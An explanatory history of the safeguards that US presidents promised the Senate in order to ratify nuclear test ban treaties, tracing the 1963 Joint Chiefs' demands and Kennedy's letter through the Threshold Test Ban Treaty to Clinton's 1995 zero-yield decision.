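# Domestic safeguards as the price of ratifying nuclear test ban treaties

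## What the treaties ban and what a safeguard is

To win the Senate's approval for a treaty that limits nuclear tests, a US president usually has to promise that the country will continue certain work under the treaty, such as funding its weapons laboratories, keeping the ability to test again and improving its means of detecting other countries' explosions. American officials call these promises safeguards. The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, asked for the first four in 1963 as the condition of their support for a partial ban, and the Senate approved that treaty by a wide margin. In 1999 six safeguards accompanied a treaty banning all nuclear explosions, but the Senate rejected that treaty. Some version of the safeguards has figured in every Senate debate on a testing treaty, according to *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*, a 2009 study by the nonpartisan Congressional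 Research Service.

### Why states test, and what each treaty forbids

States explode nuclear devices mainly to find out whether a new design works. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty Fact Sheet* (2017) explains that they cannot deploy a new model with full confidence without testing it. Tests can also check warheads already in the stockpile and show how well a missile's warhead would survive a nearby nuclear explosion. The Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty* (2016) counts 1,030 tests by the United States, 715 by the Soviet Union, 210 by France, and 45 each by Britain and China. Nearly all took place before 1996.

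Fallout made testing a public issue. *The Making of the Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1958-1963* (Burr and Montford, 2003) reports that the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain held 231 tests in the open air between 1953 and 1958. One American test in 1954, about a thousand times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb, contaminated the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. A US government study tentatively concluded in 2001 that fallout from the tests of the 1950s may have caused more than 11,000 American cancer deaths.

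The Limited Test Ban Treaty (LTBT) of 1963 dealt with fallout by banning nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water, but it did not ban underground tests. The negotiators had wanted a broader ban but could not agree on verification. Seismic instruments could not always tell a small underground explosion from an earthquake, and the Americans insisted on visiting suspicious sites. Washington treated eight to ten inspections a year as sufficient, though Kennedy would consider five or six. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would accept no more than three. So the treaty covered the places where each side trusted its ability to detect the other's tests, and underground testing became its carve-out, the activity it still permitted. Burr and Montford conclude that the treaty was a public health success but also helped the arms race continue by making underground tests routine.

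The Threshold Test Ban Treaty (TTBT), which the United States and the Soviet Union signed in 1974, narrowed that exception by capping underground weapon tests at 150 kilotons, ten times the force of the Hiroshima bomb. A companion treaty of 1976 applies the same cap to explosions for civil engineering. Neither treaty was ratified until 1990. President Carter preferred to pursue a complete ban, and President Reagan doubted that the United States could monitor the cap and had the verification terms renegotiated.

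The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) bans all nuclear explosions anywhere, for military or civil purposes. President Clinton signed it on 24 September 1996 with the pen Kennedy had used for the LTBT, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Bill Clinton Signs the Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty*. The United States reads the ban as "zero yield", meaning that no test may produce a self-sustaining nuclear chain reaction, however small. It was still unclear how far other governments shared that reading in 2009, when a congressional commission urged the five recognised nuclear powers to agree on a precise definition of what the treaty bans and permits.

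| Treaty | Signed | What it forbids | Senate vote | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LTBT | 5 August 1963 | Nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in space and under water | 80–19 (24 September 1963) | In force since 10 October 1963 |
| TTBT | 1974 | Underground weapon tests above 150 kilotons | 98–0 (25 September 1990) | In force since 1990 |
| CTBT | 24 September 1996 | All nuclear explosions | 48–51, one "present" (13 October 1999) | Not in force; the United States has signed but not ratified |

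The United States continues two activities that the zero-yield standard permits. Stockpile stewardship, which Congress established in 1993, the year after the last US test, is the programme that maintains and assesses warheads through inspection, experiment and computation instead of nuclear explosions. As part of that programme, subcritical experiments use explosives to compress nuclear material and record how it behaves, without reaching a self-sustaining chain reaction. The United States conducted 28 of these experiments between 1997 and August 2014. The US government maintains that they comply with the CTBT. In late 2026 an Iranian diplomat, Reza Najafi, told the treaty's preparatory commission that such experiments put compliance with the treaty's "objectives, provisions and spirit" in doubt, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran slams silence towards US attacks on its nuclear sites*.

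### Where the comprehensive ban stands

The CTBT has an unusually demanding rule for taking effect. Its text names 44 states that had nuclear weapons or reactors. According to NTI's *Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty (CTBT)*, the ban enters into force 180 days after the last of them ratifies. Any one of the 44 can therefore delay it indefinitely.

Tonga became the 179th state to ratify in July 2026. Robert Floyd, the head of the treaty's organisation, gave that total to the UN General Assembly at the end of August, according to The Korea Times' *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty*. The total was the same in mid-November, when *Что такое ДВЗЯИ*, an explainer in the Russian daily Kommersant, listed 188 signatures and 179 ratifications. Only 35 of the 44 states that must ratify for the treaty to enter into force have done so. Of the other nine, the United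 States, China, Egypt, Iran, Israel and Russia have signed, while India, North Korea and Pakistan have not.

Russia is the unusual case on that list because it ratified in 2000 and then revoked its ratification in November 2023. It said it did so to put itself on the same footing as the United States. It remains a signatory and still runs the 32 monitoring stations on its territory. In June 2009, 35 of the 44 required states had ratified. Indonesia's ratification later raised the number to 36, and Russia's revocation returned it to 35.

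In practice, the large nuclear powers have relied on voluntary moratoria. The American moratorium has held since 1992, although both Washington and Moscow threatened in late 2025 to resume testing. After the Senate's 1999 vote, the treaty returned to the Foreign Relations Committee's calendar, where it remains, and no president has pressed for a second vote.

### Why a third of the Senate can name a price

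The president ratifies treaties, although people often say the Senate does. The Constitution first requires the Senate's "advice and consent", with two-thirds of the senators present in favour. According to the U.S. Senate's history of the clause, the delegates who drafted the Constitution in 1787 approved a version without that threshold before adding it.

The Senate considers a treaty in two stages. Senators first consider the treaty's text, which they may amend. They then turn to a separate document, the resolution of ratification, which contains any conditions. The final vote is on this resolution, and the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) states explicitly that the Senate does not vote on approving the treaty itself. According to the manual of Senate procedure published by GPO, the government's printer, a simple majority can adopt an amendment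 or a condition, but the resolution as a whole needs two-thirds. If it passes, the president decides whether to ratify the treaty on those terms or let the matter drop.

With all 100 senators present, 34 can stop a treaty, which gives undecided senators a great deal of leverage. The Congressional Research Service described this leverage in 2009 in terms of the 67th senator, the last one whose vote a treaty needs. If 66 others are already in favour, ratification requires whatever package of promises the 67th senator demands. But at some point the 66 will decide that the drawbacks of the promises outweigh the benefits of the treaty. The treaty can be ratified only if the 67th senator's demands stay below that point.

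Doubtful senators may trade their votes for safeguards for several reasons. Some see the arguments as evenly balanced and want something to tip them, and others need political cover for a vote in favour. Others think the country is unlikely to test again anyway, so they give up little by voting for a ban and can use the vote to extract commitments to the weapons programme that would be harder to get in an ordinary year. According to the study, bargaining often changes votes on a treaty, while debate seldom does. But no safeguard will win over a senator who thinks that nothing can substitute for testing.

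Treaty supporters who hold only a simple majority can write promises into the resolution on their own, but they need the other side's help to pass it. A hostile majority could also use the simple-majority rule to add terms that the treaty's supporters could not accept.

### What counts as a safeguard

A safeguard is a step that a country promises to take on its own, within a treaty's terms, to offset the risks it sees in the treaty. The lists of 1963 and 1990 lettered the promises, starting with Safeguard A, and the 1999 text numbered them 1 to 6. Together they cover weapons research, the laboratories and their staff, the ability to test again, the monitoring of other countries and, from the 1990s, the circumstances in which the United States would leave the treaty. One recurring measure is test readiness, the time needed to carry out a nuclear test once a president orders it. In early 2002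 it was 24 to 36 months.

Unlike the amendments and reservations that senators also ask for, a safeguard changes neither the treaty's text nor the United States' obligations under it, and foreign governments have no say in it. An amendment changes the text, so the president cannot ratify the treaty without reopening negotiations with every other party. A reservation leaves the text alone but changes the United States' obligations, and other parties may object to it. The Congressional Research Service's *Reservations, Understandings, Declarations, and Other Conditions to Treaties* (2022) gives the example of a treaty restricting incendiary weapons, which the Senate approved while reserving a right to use them where they would reduce civilian casualties.

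A safeguard is therefore convenient to offer once the diplomats have finished. According to Woolf (2015), in *Arms Control Ratification*, between the end of the Second World War and 2015 the Senate amended no arms control treaty that a president had signed, and it attached reservations that went to the other parties only twice. Instead, it attached conditions on American policy, in growing numbers from the late 1980s, including nearly 30 to the Chemical Weapons Convention and 14 to the New START agreement with Russia, along with a dozen declarations. These often called for spending on the weapons that the treaty limited. The test ban safeguards are an early and well-documented example of this practice.

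Because a safeguard is not an obligation to anyone abroad, only Americans can enforce it, and no other party to the treaty can complain if the United States lets it lapse.

The CTBT provides for a worldwide network of 337 monitoring facilities, more than nine-tenths of which now exist, and for teams that could visit the site of a suspected test. Those visits can begin only after the treaty enters into force, as Floyd explained to the Kommersant correspondent Chernenko in *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*. These treaty measures apply to every party, whereas a safeguard on monitoring commits the United States to improve its own sensors and intelligence. The International Atomic Energy Agency also uses the word "safeguards" for its inspections of civilian nuclear facilities, which are unrelated to the domestic safeguards discussed here.

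### A letter, a declaration and a binding condition

Safeguards have taken three legal forms, each harder for a later president to set aside than the one before.

President Kennedy promised the 1963 safeguards in a letter to the Senate leaders of both parties on 10 September. He gave them "unqualified and unequivocal assurances" that he would do what the Joint Chiefs had asked. Such a letter carries the president's authority and puts his reputation at stake, but it does not legally bind his successors. In 1976 President Ford was able to weaken one of the promises by his own decision.

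The Senate put the 1990 safeguards into the resolution of ratification as a declaration. This made them a formal part of the record of consent, but a declaration expresses the Senate's opinion and does not require anyone to act. The wording was also soft, making the safeguards "an important ingredient" in decisions on national security programmes only so far as national interests and resources allowed.

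The CTBT safeguards also began as a presidential announcement. Clinton announced six in 1995, before the treaty was complete, and repeated them when he sent it to the Senate in 1997. In 1999 the treaty's supporters proposed making them conditions "binding upon the President". Presenting the proposal, Senator Joseph Biden argued that Clinton's announcement was only a statement of policy, which the next president could drop, whereas a condition in the resolution would bind every president. The legal reasoning is sound as far as it goes, because a president who ratifies a treaty accepts the conditions the Senate attaches to its consent, and one who dislikes them can only decline to ratify. The Senate adopted the conditions without dissent on 12 October 1999, but they never took effect because it rejected the treaty the next day.

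## The 1963 bargain over the Limited Test Ban Treaty

The safeguards of 1963 began as objections to a treaty that the Joint Chiefs of Staff did not want. That April, according to Burr and Montford, the Chiefs argued that only "an energetic test program in all environments" could keep the United States ahead in nuclear weapons. They told Secretary of Defense Robert McNamara in a memorandum that they did not oppose a "fully effective" ban in concept, but worried about one without effective means of verifying Soviet compliance. Kennedy could not ignore them, because Burr and Montford conclude that their opposition would have doomed a treaty in the Senate if they had testified against it.

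### The Chiefs' objections in July

On 2 July 1963, in a speech in East Berlin, Khrushchev proposed a ban on tests everywhere except underground. Kennedy sent the diplomat Averell Harriman to Moscow to negotiate, and on 16 July the Chiefs gave McNamara their view of such a treaty. The Joint Chiefs of Staff's *Unsigned Memorandum to McNamara, July 16* (1963) contains six criteria:

- Giving up all but underground tests must not significantly weaken the United States relative to the Soviet Union, which must not hold an important lead in nuclear technology when the treaty is ratified.
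- Secret Soviet tests must not significantly change that balance either.
- The United States must test underground often enough to keep making progress.
- It must stay ready to test in the atmosphere.
- It must treat reasonable evidence of a forbidden test as a violation, and be willing to leave the treaty on that evidence.
- Leaving must be simple and quick.

The Chiefs had "reasonable doubt" that the treaty would meet the criteria on the military balance and on secret tests. The treaty would stop the United States from testing very large weapons, of 10 to 100 megatons (a megaton is the force of a million tons of conventional explosive). American scientists could no longer use open-air tests to study how an explosion's electromagnetic pulse affects missile silos, whether warheads would get through a Soviet missile defence, or how to build an American defence. Troops could not train with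 real battlefield nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union would lose less, because it had probably learned much of this from its earlier tests.

The Chiefs also thought the Soviet Union might cheat. They estimated that it could explode devices of up to 20 kilotons at high altitude over remote parts of the southern hemisphere, test under water, and occasionally fire a very large device in outer space. They thought the Soviets could be reasonably confident that the United States would either miss such tests or fail to prove them. Even where detection was likely, the Chiefs worried about proof. Before leaving the treaty, the government would need agreement among its own experts that a violation had occurred, evidence that would persuade world opinion, and a case that the violation was serious enough to justify leaving despite pressure from friendly and neutral countries to overlook it.

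The Chiefs concluded that the treaty would be "militarily disadvantageous", to a degree they found hard to measure, and that only "overriding nonmilitary considerations" could put it in the national interest. They saw fewer risks in it than in a comprehensive ban because the United States had more experience of underground testing than the Soviet Union, and enough underground testing would keep the weapons laboratories active and their key scientists in place. Safeguards A and B follow the same reasoning.

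### The case for acceptance in August

The negotiators initialled the treaty on 25 July, and ministers signed it in Moscow on 5 August. Kennedy sent it to the Senate three days later with his *Special Message to the Senate on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963). The Joint Chiefs of Staff therefore had to judge a finished text when they completed their *JCS Statement on the Three-Environment Nuclear Test Ban Treaty, August 12*. They wrote that they had deliberately set aside their former positions.

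The Joint Chiefs of Staff had four criteria for a treaty. The United States should not accept limits that would prevent it from overcoming a significant Soviet lead in any militarily important field. Successful Soviet cheating must not seriously upset the military balance. The United States must be able to withdraw without complications or undue delay. If the treaty failed either of the first two criteria, it had to bring "adequate compensatory advantages elsewhere".

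The criterion on compensating advantages was new, and it made approval possible. In July the Chiefs had reached a negative military verdict and left others to weigh it against the nonmilitary gains, but in August they included those gains in their own assessment.

The Joint Chiefs' technical comparison still did not favour the treaty. They believed that the Soviet Union led in very large weapons, in knowledge of their effects and in getting more force from a large device of a given weight. They thought the two countries were about even at intermediate yields and the United States was somewhat ahead at low ones. The Soviets also seemed further advanced in missile defence, although the Chiefs noted that the American system did not depend on atmospheric tests. If both sides obeyed the treaty, the United States could not overtake the Soviet lead in large weapons, while the Soviets could probably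 catch up in small ones by testing underground.

The Chiefs gave several reasons for tolerating this imbalance. Technology was only one part of military strength. They judged the United States clearly ahead in its ability to wage strategic nuclear war, based on the number of weapons and the variety of aircraft and missiles that could deliver them. They had not previously attached importance to weapons as large as those the treaty would rule out. Catching up in small weapons would also be very expensive for the Soviet Union, whose resources were already strained.

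The treaty's political benefits were decisive for the Chiefs. China opposed the treaty and was preparing its own nuclear tests, and its leaders saw Soviet participation in the talks as a move against them. Burr and Montford recount that while Harriman was negotiating in Moscow, Deng Xiaoping was also there, attacking Soviet policy on a range of issues. The Chiefs reasoned that if the treaty divided the communist powers further, the gain would "compensate for foreseeable fluctuations in nuclear technology". They also hoped that a treaty with signatories on both sides of the Cold War would slow the spread of nuclear weapons and reduce tension.

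These gains were less certain than the technical losses, and the Chiefs wrote of them in conditional terms. The hope about China was better founded than the hope about proliferation. Secretary of State Dean Rusk told senators, in testimony reprinted in the Congressional Record (1963) for 19 September, that the treaty had provoked China's attack on the Soviet Union "in the sharpest possible form", and Burr and Montford agree that it deepened the split. But some of Kennedy's own advisers doubted that the treaty would stop a determined country from developing nuclear weapons, since it could test them underground.

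### Four safeguards and the fears behind them

Political gains might offset the treaty's military disadvantages, but the Chiefs also wanted to reduce them, so they listed four safeguards, lettered a to d.

**Safeguard A** called for "comprehensive, aggressive, and continuing underground nuclear test programs" to add to American knowledge and improve weapons in every area of military significance. The Chiefs expected Soviet scientists to use underground tests to close the gap in small weapons, so the United States could keep its lead only by testing as well. The treaty set one limit on this work by forbidding any underground explosion that spreads radioactive debris beyond the borders of the country conducting it.

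**Safeguard B** called for modern laboratories and research programmes that would "attract, retain and insure the continued application" of the country's scientific talent. The Chiefs feared that the weapons designers would leave, a concern Kennedy had also voiced. A letter to him of 24 September 1963, printed in the Congressional Record as *Overcoming Risks and Disadvantages of Test Ban Treaty Costly but Vital*, repeated his warning that "we cannot keep top-flight scientists concentrating on" an experiment that might never take place. Still, the laboratories had enlarged their staffs during the testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961, as William Fulbright, the chairman of the Senate Foreign Relations Committee, pointed out in the debate of 11 September. But everyone involved knew that the moratorium might end at any time, which gave scientists a reason to stay that a lasting treaty might not.

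**Safeguard C** called for the facilities and resources to start atmospheric tests promptly if national security required them or if the Soviet Union broke the treaty. The Chiefs worried about "an abrupt abrogation by the Soviets", followed by a full series of atmospheric tests. The Soviet Union had done something similar on 1 September 1961, when it ended the testing moratorium and began testing at once. The United States responded with an underground test within about two weeks, but Kennedy did not resume atmospheric testing until the spring of 1962.

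**Safeguard D** called for better means of monitoring the treaty and detecting violations, "within feasible and practical limits". It addressed the fear of cheating, which worried the Chiefs less than it had in July. They now thought that the United States had a fairly high probability of detecting secret tests in the atmosphere or under water, depending on their size, and that cost, difficulty and the danger of discovery would severely restrict testing in space. The Chiefs also wanted to keep up American knowledge of "Sino-Soviet nuclear activity, capabilities, and achievements", which meant gathering intelligence on Soviet work that the treaty permitted and on China, which would not be bound by the treaty.

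The four safeguards did not address what the Chiefs called their most serious reservation. They feared "a euphoria in the West" that would dull vigilance and make Americans and their allies less willing to pay for defence. Some senators already saw signs of it. One told the Senate on 6 September that, judging by his mail and that of most of his colleagues, people believed the threat of nuclear war had gone and world disarmament was near. Money for laboratories and test sites could not change the public mood, but it would commit the government to visible military effort after the signing. The Chiefs also wanted ratification to come with evidence of "a clear intent to maintain and improve the military posture of the West", which went well beyond the four safeguards.

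### Conditions that were not criteria

Later accounts usually say that the Chiefs made their support conditional on the safeguards. That is a fair summary, though the August statement expresses the condition indirectly.

In July, the criteria for judging the treaty had included continued underground testing and readiness to test in the atmosphere. In August the Chiefs removed both from the list, describing them as "a closely related matter, but not as a criterion for the treaty itself". A senator could have concluded from that wording that the treaty was acceptable on its merits and that the safeguards were merely good advice.

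The rest of the statement does not support that reading. The Chiefs judged that any Soviet gains from cheating would be a relatively minor factor "if adequate safeguards are maintained". Near the end, they said that if the United States ratified the treaty, it "must" test vigorously underground and be able to resume atmospheric tests at short notice. They concluded that the country could accept the treaty's risks "if adequate safeguards are established".

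The distinction between criteria and safeguards still made practical sense. The criteria applied to the treaty's finished terms, while the safeguards concerned American conduct, so the Chiefs could approve the text and direct their demands to the president and Congress. For example, the treaty lets a party withdraw on three months' notice if it decides that "extraordinary events" have endangered its supreme interests, and the Chiefs found this satisfactory and asked for nothing more. But the treaty did not oblige the United States to keep a test site in the Pacific or a laboratory in New Mexico, so the Chiefs needed the president and Congress to promise these things.

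The word "adequate" was vague. The Chiefs gave no number of tests, no budget and no deadline for resuming atmospheric explosions, so senators who wanted these details had to ask for them.

### The hearings and the Stennis subcommittee

The Foreign Relations Committee held hearings in August, and members of the Senate's armed services and atomic energy committees took part. The fullest contemporary summary is *Senate Approves Test Ban* (1963), in the Federation of American Scientists' newsletter. The federation favoured the treaty and sent two witnesses to support it, so its judgements of the opposing side warrant some caution.

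McNamara gave the committee a more confident assessment than the Chiefs had. He conceded the Soviet lead in weapons of tens of megatons, but argued that smaller weapons destroyed more targets for the same resources and were easier to protect from a first strike. The Chiefs saw a Soviet lead in missile defence, but he judged the two countries' design efforts comparable. He expected the treaty to slow Soviet progress and so prolong American superiority. Of the heads of the two main weapons laboratories, Norris Bradbury of Los Alamos supported the treaty and John Foster of Livermore opposed it. The physicist Edward Teller also opposed it, arguing that the country needed atmospheric tests to perfect a missile defence.

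The safeguards were much discussed, but according to the newsletter, almost nobody questioned the need for them. The argument was over how much they required. Several technical witnesses suggested that the ban did not in itself call for a great increase in testing or preparation. Some worried that the United States would have to wait 90 days before it could leave the treaty and test. George Kistiakowsky, who had been President Eisenhower's science adviser, answered that a typical weapon system took three to eight years to develop, so a three-month delay would matter little. This was a good answer to the fear of losing a long technological race, but not to Teller's scenario, in which the Soviets would use a quick burst of tests to prove a defence they had already built.

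The administration nevertheless promised more, announcing that it would expand underground testing beyond what it had planned for the 1964 fiscal year. The talk of readiness and new programmes became so intense that some witnesses thought the treaty might speed up the arms race, and the *New York Times* reminded its readers that this was not the treaty's purpose. The committee voted 16 to 1 for approval and reported on 3 September.

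A second Senate panel, the Preparedness Investigating Subcommittee of the Armed Services Committee, reached the opposite view. Chaired by John Stennis, a Mississippi Democrat, it had been studying test ban proposals since September 1962. The record of its sessions between May and August 1963, the Senate Committee on Armed Services' *Military aspects and implications of nuclear test ban proposals and related matters*, fills 996 pages. Stennis held the sessions in private because they dealt with secret information. One witness was General Thomas Power, head of the Strategic Air Command, which controlled the country's nuclear bombers and land-based missiles. Time's *Defense* reported that Power appeared without warning McNamara or the Pentagon's other civilian leaders and openly disagreed with their position.

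On 6 September, Stennis told the Senate in his statement *Interim Report on Military and Technical Implications of the Partial Test Ban Treaty* (1963) that his subcommittee would publish its findings early the following week. Speaking only for himself, he added that he would vote against the treaty because he considered its military risks unacceptable. The subcommittee released Power's testimony that day, but officials could not clear the rest of the testimony for printing before the debate ended, so senators who wanted to read it had to visit the subcommittee's office.

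In its report, the subcommittee found "serious—perhaps even formidable—military and technical disadvantages" in the treaty. The *F.A.S. Newsletter* said that the report's narrow military emphasis had reduced its effect, noting that the report quoted only three American generals and a Soviet marshal. The report still threatened Kennedy's position because it gave doubtful senators an official reason to vote no and came from the committee that dealt with the armed forces.

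Some uncommitted senators needed assurance that voting for the treaty would not weaken the country, rather than persuasion that it was good. The senator who had described his mail on 6 September expected to vote for it reluctantly, because he thought rejection would damage American moral leadership. He complained that the country had been "blackjacked" into approval, because 86 nations had signed before the Foreign Relations Committee reported the treaty. The administration's witnesses had so far given such assurance only piecemeal, in committee.

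### Kennedy's letter

On the morning of Monday 9 September, Senate Majority Leader Mike Mansfield, a Democrat, and Minority Leader Everett Dirksen, a Republican, went to see Kennedy and suggested that he put his policy in writing. He agreed, and the Senate opened its debate shortly afterwards, according to N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Senate Begins Debate*. Fulbright opened the administration's case by calling the treaty "both safe and wise".

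Kennedy dated his reply 10 September, sent identical copies to both men and released it the next day. The *Letter to Senate Leaders Restating the Administration's Views on the Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963) presents its eight assurances as a restatement of what officials had already told the committees. Four of them correspond to the Chiefs' safeguards, but in different wording and order.

| Demand | Chiefs, 16 July | Chiefs, 12 August | Kennedy, 10 September |
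|---|---|---|---|
| Continued underground tests | Criterion | Safeguard A | Assurance 1 |
| Strong laboratories | Mentioned as a benefit of underground tests | Safeguard B | Assurance 7 |
| Readiness to test in the atmosphere | Criterion | Safeguard C | Assurance 2 |
| Better monitoring | No demand | Safeguard D | Assurance 3 |
| Simple withdrawal | Criterion | Criterion, which the treaty met | No separate assurance |

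Kennedy was more specific than the Chiefs about resources for underground testing, promising the "equipment, facilities, personnel and funds" to carry it forward vigorously. But his promise applied only until changes in other countries' policies made a more comprehensive treaty possible, a goal that the Chiefs' text did not mention.

His promise on monitoring was narrower than Safeguard D. He promised to expand and improve the facilities for detecting violations "as required", but he did not repeat the Chiefs' request for continued knowledge of Soviet and Chinese nuclear work in general. On readiness, he said that the United States would keep the right to resume atmospheric tests "forthwith" if the Soviets tested in violation of the treaty, but he did not say how long that would take. His assurance about the laboratories went further than the Chiefs' text, because he tied it to a "vigorous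 program of weapons development" and to strategic forces able to destroy an aggressor even after a surprise attack. This partly addressed the fear of euphoria, which the *F.A.S. Newsletter* gives as the reason for the letter.

The other four assurances dealt with worries that the Chiefs had not listed among their safeguards. Two arose from the treaty's ban on any nuclear weapon test "or any other nuclear explosion" in the three environments. Some people feared that this wording would forbid the United States to use nuclear weapons in war. Eisenhower had raised the matter with the Foreign Relations Committee on 23 August, and Kennedy replied that the treaty did not limit the president's authority to use nuclear weapons in defence of the country or its allies.

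The same phrase did restrict explosions for peaceful purposes. Kennedy promised to keep developing these through underground tests and to seek international agreement to allow atmospheric explosions once they became useful for construction or other civil work. That agreement would have required Soviet consent, since all three original parties must approve any amendment to the treaty.

The treaty was open to every state, which posed a diplomatic problem because the United States did not recognise East Germany as one. Kennedy stated that East Germany's authorities could not gain recognition by signing. Soviet military personnel also remained in Cuba after the missile crisis of the previous October, and Kennedy promised "all necessary action" if anyone used the island to get around the treaty.

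Some of these eight points, such as those on wartime use and East Germany, only explained what the treaty meant. The four that matched the safeguards would cost money every year, which Kennedy could not provide alone, so the senators who had asked for these promises would have to help fund them. He gave his assurances "in confidence that the Congress will share and support" the policies behind them.

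### The debate and the vote

Dirksen read the letter to the Senate on 11 September and announced his support for the treaty. The Congressional Research Service considers the assurances instrumental in winning him over. The same day, in an exchange printed as *Nuclear Test Ban Treaty* (1963), Fulbright told Vance Hartke, a Democrat from Indiana, that the letter confirmed "from the highest authority" what officials had told his committee about underground tests, laboratories, readiness and detection. Hartke had brought a list of his constituents' worries, including whether the country could still use nuclear weapons to defend itself. He cited the president's assurances on underground testing and readiness when he announced he would vote for the treaty.

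Other supporters wanted something different from the treaty. In a speech in the Congressional Record (1963) for 11 September, Frank Church, a Democrat from Idaho, compared the two powers to gunmen facing each other on a log across a chasm, each with his pistol cocked. He said the treaty would let both take one step back. He accepted that the United States must stay prepared to resume testing if the Soviets defaulted, but he hoped the treaty would slow the development of costly weapons and free money for schools, transport and industry. These hopes were hard to reconcile with Kennedy's letter, which promised vigorous weapons development. Senators with opposite expectations could still vote for the treaty because it restricted tests without setting how much either country would spend on weapons.

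Some opponents distrusted the Soviet government too much for any promise about American conduct to win them over. Frank Lausche, an Ohio Democrat, listed agreements it had broken, from Poland to Cuba, and concluded that the treaty gave it military advantages. Willis Robertson, a Virginia Democrat, also announced that he would vote against the treaty. Richard Russell of Georgia, a powerful member of the Armed Services Committee, joined Stennis in opposing it. Henry Jackson and Stuart Symington, two Democrats with a reputation for expertise in military affairs, supported it, although the *F.A.S. Newsletter* described their support as "far from enthusiastic".

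The Senate defeated opponents' proposed reservations and approved the treaty on 24 September by 80 votes to 19, 14 more than it needed. Officials had predicted at least 80 votes in late July, before either the Chiefs' statement or Kennedy's letter, as N.Z.P.A.-Reuter's *Test Ban Treaty* reported at the time. Many senators who voted yes, including some powerful committee members, still doubted the wisdom of any agreement with the Soviet Union that could affect American security. According to the newsletter, their reluctance was already holding back Kennedy's plans for further arms control.

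## Six safeguards for the comprehensive ban and the Senate's refusal in 1999

The 1963 bargain depended on underground testing. Kennedy had promised the Joint Chiefs a vigorous programme of underground tests, which gave the weapons laboratories much of their work. A comprehensive ban would end those tests, so a president who wanted the support of the military and the laboratories had to offer them something else. President Clinton offered six safeguards, built around a research programme that Congress had created the year after testing stopped.

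### How the tests stopped

Safeguard A had already become milder by then. In 1963 it called for "aggressive" underground tests, but the Senate changed this to "effective and continuing" tests, within whatever limits treaties imposed, when it approved the TTBT in 1990. Two years later, with the Cold War over, Congress suspended the tests. According to the Congressional Research Service, it put a nine-month moratorium in an energy and water spending bill that President George H. W. Bush signed on 2 October 1992.

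The law allowed up to 15 more tests before a comprehensive ban, which its supporters hoped to see by 1996. Bush thought this too few. In January 1993 he told Congress that such a limited programme would not prepare American scientists to keep the stockpile safe and reliable without testing. Clinton, who took office that month, conducted none of the 15 tests and extended the moratorium.

In 1993 Congress used the annual defence authorisation act to establish the Stockpile Stewardship Program as a replacement for underground testing. The program was to preserve the country's "core intellectual and technical competencies" in nuclear weapons, from design and manufacture to the certification of finished warheads. The preceding section of the act barred any spending on the ability to test in the atmosphere, which ended the original purpose of Safeguard C, in place since 1963. Negotiations on the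 CTBT opened only in January 1994, so stewardship began as a response to the testing moratorium and later became part of a treaty bargain.

### What the laboratories and the Pentagon had wanted

The laboratories would have preferred to stop testing more gradually. Their directors explained their position in letters to Jon Kyl, an Arizona Republican who opposed the treaty. The letters appear in the Senate Committee on Governmental Affairs' *Safety and Reliability of the U.S. Nuclear Deterrent* (1997), the record of a hearing held a month after Clinton sent the treaty to the Senate.

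Siegfried Hecker, who ran Los Alamos until that year, wrote that his laboratory had favoured conducting the 15 tests to prepare for a ban. The administration had ruled them out "for policy reasons". Bruce Tarter, the director of Livermore, said that a useful test of a warhead's reliability needed a yield of at least about 500 tons, a thirtieth of the Hiroshima bomb's, but that a few pounds would be enough to check some aspects of safety.

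Both men were describing a preference that predated the moratorium. Robert Barker, an assistant to Tarter and a critic of the treaty, told the committee that Congress had ordered a programme in the late 1980s to make the stockpile less dependent on testing. Scientists would have improved their computer models and laboratory experiments while testing continued, and compared their predictions with real explosions before anyone decided to stop, but the moratorium made that comparison impossible. Thad Cochran, the Republican who chaired the hearing, said laboratory and Energy Department officials had told his staff almost unanimously that they would rather delay joining the treaty until stewardship was further along.

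Kyl asked Tarter why Livermore had given up its long-held view that testing was essential. Tarter replied that the view "has not changed in a fundamental way". The laboratory's task had changed, from designing new weapons to looking after existing ones, and he thought it could do the new job without explosions if the programme received enough money. He still thought he probably could not certify an entirely new warhead without testing it.

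The administration was divided over the smallest tests, called hydronuclear experiments, in which scientists let a weapon's core briefly begin a chain reaction with a yield equal to a few pounds of conventional explosive. Energy Secretary Hazel O'Leary, whose department owned the laboratories, wrote to Clinton on 8 September 1994 to urge him not to conduct or prepare for them. She argued that the stockpile was sound without such experiments, and warned that announcing them would give reluctant governments an excuse to resist a test ban just before the 1995 conference that was to decide whether to extend the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. A senator later had her memorandum printed in the Congressional Record for 13 October 1999.

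Harold Smith, staff director of the Nuclear Weapons Council, which brings together the Defense Department, the Joint Chiefs and the Energy Department, disagreed with nearly every point. He wrote to the council's chairman that scientists should conduct hydronuclear experiments while the warheads were still sound, because otherwise they would have no baseline for judging a faulty one. He argued that no other technique could test a real, unaltered core. He also complained that O'Leary had gone around the agencies' agreed procedure and that neither the Pentagon nor the Joint Staff had received a copy of her letter. Smith's staff opinion shows that Pentagon officials responsible for the stockpile were asking for more than the president eventually allowed, but it does not establish what yield the Chiefs themselves wanted.

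### The decision of 11 August 1995

The non-proliferation conference ended in May 1995 with an agreement to complete a test ban by 1996. That August, in *Remarks Announcing a Comprehensive Nuclear Weapons Test Ban*, Clinton (1995) committed the United States to the strictest form of ban, a "true zero yield" treaty that ruled out both Tarter's 500-ton tests and hydronuclear experiments. He also set out safeguards that would "define the conditions under which the United States will enter into" the treaty.

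The laboratories were promised money and political backing in return for giving up tests. Clinton said that stewardship would need sustained support from both parties "over the next decade and beyond", and pledged to work with Congress to secure it. By 1999 the plan was to spend $45 billion over ten years. Critics later called the arrangement a payoff. Hecker said it improved morale among his staff. In August 1995 they were discouraged and some of the best were leaving, but two years later good people were joining the weapons programme again.

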